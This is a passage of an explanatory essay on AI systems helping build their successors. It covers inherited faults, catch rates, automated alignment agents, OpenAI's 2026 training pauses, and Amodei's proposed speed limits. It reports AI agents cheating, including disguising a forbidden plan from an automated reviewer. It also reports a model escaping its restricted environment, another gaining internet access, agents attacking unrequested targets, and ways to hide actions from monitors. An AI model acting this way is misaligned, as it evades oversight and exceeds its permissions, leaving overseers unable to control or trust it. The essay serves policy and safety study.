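where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 15 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is steady growth, and wages would still become a shrinking share of it.

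The claim that freedom would be temporary is less certain. If models stopped improving before they could choose goals well, people could keep doing the higher-level work for decades. They might enjoy these jobs, but there might not be many of them. If 100 people could do the work of 10,000, demand for that work would have to grow a hundredfold for the other 9,900 to keep similar jobs.

The concern about mistakes depends most on how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow, a government could see that a tax on compute had failed or that one company had become too powerful, and change the rules before the next generation of models arrived. Rapid progress would leave less time to do this, and by then the people harmed by the mistake might have lost much of their power to demand a correction.

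## Could people keep control when models build models?

People can correct a model as long as they notice what is wrong with it and still have time to act. Both become harder when the model helps build its successor, because an unnoticed fault can pass to the next model, which may then help build the one after. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend, could become more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control.

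### How a fault could reach the next model

A model can pass faults to its successor through the training data it writes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence, the experiments on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In one example, a "teacher" model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trains only on those numbers, but it sometimes picks up the obsession and answers a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

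A person checking the data would have seen only numbers. If the teacher tended to deceive people instead of liking cats, checking the data might not keep that tendency out of the student.

It is unclear how far this applies to real AI development. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Another team later found it in a small Gemma model, but their paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a laboratory that trains all of a model's weights has less to worry about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA also explains the GPT results. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. A successor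 trained from scratch should therefore be safer than one made by further training a copy of the old model.

A model can also pass on a fault through the graders it builds. Suppose a model slightly overrates confident answers, and a laboratory uses it to score its successor's practice tasks. The successor learns to sound more confident than it should. If the successor then grades another model, it may overrate confidence even more. Tests written by the same family of models could easily miss the problem.

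The remaining route is code that no person has read. A bug that dropped some safety examples from the training data would change the model without showing up in any answer a reviewer checked. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that such flaws may be undetectable once they reach a trained model, and that removing them means retraining it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Another, known as roon, says that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the model to read another's output, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

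Those two remarks are only anecdotes, but Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects. The projects were producing more code, while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. They expect AI to produce more work than reviewers can handle long before any of it is too clever for an expert to understand. They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new software library became worse at understanding and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. People who rely on AI may therefore lose some of the skill they need to check its work.

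### Do inherited faults die out or build up?

Whether people could keep control depends on how many faults each round of checks catches. Suppose a model has 100 uncorrected faults, and each would lead to 1.5 faults in the successor if nobody checked, because every fault carries over and half of them cause another. The successor would then have 150 faults. If checks catch half of those, 75 remain, and the next model has about 56. The number of faults stays constant if checks catch one third of them, since two thirds of 1.5 is 1. This works like Burtsev's reproduction number, applied to faults instead of discoveries.

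| Share of faults that the checks catch | Faults after 5 generations | Faults after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 24 | 6 |
| One third | 100 | 100 |
| One fifth | 249 | 619 |
| Half of most faults, but never the 5 that are invisible to the checks, or their descendants | 61 | 294 |
| Half in the first round, then 5 percentage points less each round | 57 | 189 |

In this example, a catch rate of one third would only keep the number steady. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught about that share of past bugs, but the comparison is very rough because those bugs were harder to find than most and the figure of 1.5 is made up.

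The last two rows are more worrying than the third, because the checks seem to work at first. With five invisible faults among the original 100, the checks catch 47.5 per cent in the first round, which is only slightly worse than catching half. But the visible faults disappear while the invisible ones increase, and after ten generations almost all of the 294 faults are invisible. In the last row, the number of faults falls to 54 by the fourth generation, then starts to rise. A catch rate could decline like this if the graders inherited faults, or if staff understood less of the work each year.

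Each generation would also introduce new faults. If the checks caught half of the inherited faults and 20 new ones slipped through every time, the total would settle at 40 instead of falling to zero. Counting faults also treats them all as equally serious, when one well-hidden flaw could matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

### Using AI to correct AI

The catch rate could also rise, because AI can help find and remove faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a way to train the behaviour out of a small open model, and train the model for about 30 minutes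 on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings.

The score on each benchmark measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the new training closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

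For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, elicited less of it in nearly every case. These results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and not just their test scores.

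Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. But an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Even if good researchers would win with time to revise their ideas,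 a laboratory could afford to try many more ideas with agents.

Another of their tests comes closer to a model working on its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 per cent. Petri was used both to guide the search and to measure the result, so the true gap may be wider. The early version had also received some alignment training before the test.

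All of this depends on having a benchmark for the failure. These agents could not work on the invisible faults in the table, because there would be no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes sooner. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days.

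Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 ran both the agents and the reviewer, so the reviewer could share the agents' blind spots.

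### Should anyone build such systems?

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune gives a broader argument for going ahead. Clune is a computer scientist who recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which works on self-improving AI. He thinks that superintelligence could cure all diseases and create enormous abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he wants people who care about safety to help build it. And he argues that self-improving systems can make AI safer by searching for surprising weaknesses in models and patching them.

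Chen and colleagues' results support this last point, at least for measurable weaknesses. The claim of inevitability is weaker, since people who start companies because they think a technology is inevitable make it arrive sooner. Clune also has a financial interest in the answer, although he says he has thought about the question for more than a decade and takes the dangers extremely seriously.

Opponents doubt that anyone can make the process safe while it is running. Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in a passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He argues that the driver should stop, because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough when the driver doesn't know where the edge is. Paul Christiano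 has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to thezvi. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The fog comparison is persuasive if the danger arrives without warning. But if faults build up gradually and visibly, slowing down helps a lot because it leaves time to stop. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether there would be a warning and whether anyone would act on it.

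### What would count as a warning?

The laboratories have set some thresholds for themselves. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and a few days later it said that it had. OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for self-improvement the same month, according to the blog post *2027*. Crossing Anthropic's threshold brings extra precautions but does not stop the company's AI development.

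Outsiders can check very little of the evidence behind these judgements. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's redacted report on Anthropic came out shortly before a stock-market listing in which the company sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. A company about to list its shares may want to convince investors that its AI is improving very fast and regulators that the process is under control.

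Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and independent researchers could track. Several concern what they call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can make AI development harder to oversee, by producing more decisions to check and by leaving people less able to check them. It can also make oversight easier, since AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which human employees would not tolerate.

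Some of the proposed measures would help estimate the catch rate in the table. A laboratory could instruct a model to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research environment and count how often the usual checks catch the sabotage. It could also go back over finished work and compare how many defects turned up under different levels of human review. Other measures take less effort, such as listing the actions AI may take without approval or tracking the share of research spending that goes on computing. Chan and colleagues think the measures are most useful in combination. For example, a rise in both AI's involvement in high-stakes decisions and the defects in its work would worry them more than either trend alone.

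In these tests, a laboratory can plant only the kinds of sabotage that somebody has thought of, so other kinds go untested. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of the measures would show that the risk had become too high, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of automation at which it would restrict its work. Setting such a level is hard. They quote a researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues who thinks that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent.

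They propose testing the people instead of the models. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a laboratory trains its models, and question the team responsible for it. The team would have to explain the work without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team understood a key part, the team would have to stop that work and any release that depended on it until somebody did. After repeated failures, the team's unit would lose its authority to release anything.

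This gives a clear reason to stop, which the other measures lack. It would probably work best against unread code. It would do much less about a trait hidden in training data, because Bodkin and colleagues don't expect teams to explain why a model behaves as it does. Nobody in the field can reliably do that, so a team could pass the audit honestly and still hand on the trait.

OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure of pace. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, it published the history of its models' perplexity after their initial training and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is easy to compute, but companies would have to agree on which text to test. It also misses the gains from post-training, so a laboratory could make its models much better at AI research without lowering their perplexity.

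OpenAI has also called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough. The developer bears the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence would be a reason to wait. Bodkin and colleagues cite an outline of such a case for deploying powerful models that might be misaligned, but say nobody has yet demonstrated one.

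### OpenAI's pauses

Press accounts attribute OpenAI's 2026 training pauses to security failures, not to any measure of how much research its models were doing. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model got out of its restricted environment. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

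OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways to do it. The company fixed those weaknesses, tightened its monitoring and restarted training on 1 October. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

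In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

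These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible. But they were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to start again. A pause like this suits a problem that engineers can find and fix within days. It would be much less useful against a fault that passed unnoticed from model to model, because no incident would trigger the pause.

### Amodei's speed limit

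Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down before something goes wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay links to an open letter with a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

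He proposes three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify them.

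Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers could have learned little about alignment by studying them. Current models are capable enough to show what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the overall pace of progress and the use of new models to build their successors. Common Dreams reports that the limit on building successors could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may work on the next one.

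Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, and the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It has also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities.

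Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, an assumption he considers optimistic.

| Wait per generation | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's promise) | 84 days |
| 60 days | About 12 months |
| 90 days | About 18 months |

On these numbers, only the proposed law would cause a delay close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Even then, the real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited for permission to use the new one.

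The wait does come at the right moment, between the end of one model's training and the start of its work on the next. If evaluators used it to raise the catch rate from a fifth to a half, faults in the earlier example would shrink by a quarter in each generation instead of growing by a fifth. Two weeks is enough to run many automated tests, but it leaves little time for a fault that shows only over several days of work, especially if the laboratory then has to find the cause and retrain part of the model.

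Other critics reject the strategy behind the speed limit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptably small, because nothing else would justify building the technology. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors, but admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit doesn't justify the faster pace, because he considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low. Punto Informatico adds that the company kept announcing more powerful models after its chief executive had called for a slower pace.

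Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, agrees in *Iron Makes Iron* that it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. He supports laws against this worldwide, but he fears that the campaign against this narrow danger will turn into hostility to any use of AI to improve AI, which would harm medicine, economic growth and national security. The distinction between the narrow danger and other uses of AI is useful, but it may be hard to apply to a laboratory where people approve code that they haven't read.

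### What a verified pause would require

A company can pause alone whenever it likes. Suppose the leading laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months while the rival continues at the same speed. The rival catches up after three months and is three months ahead when the pause ends. The pause has delayed the world's most advanced model by only three months, and a different company now owns it. If that company is less careful, everyone may be worse off.

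For this reason, Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if it could verify that other developers at or near the frontier were doing the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest part. As proof that rivals can check on each other, Anthropic points to arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. But verification systems for such agreements took decades to build, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The reward for cheating would also be very large, since whoever carried on in secret could take the lead.

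A pause on AI-led research might be even harder to verify than a pause on large training runs. Companies can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to test training methods, and an inspector who measured only a data centre's electricity use could not tell which they were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how companies divide their computing between the two, but the systems to classify that use still have to be developed.

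Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it holds most of the relevant evidence.

The American government has shown more interest in overseeing AI than in slowing its development. A White House accord with the leading companies recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Donald Trump did not support Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Punto Informatico, a law has a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, though Trump could still veto it.
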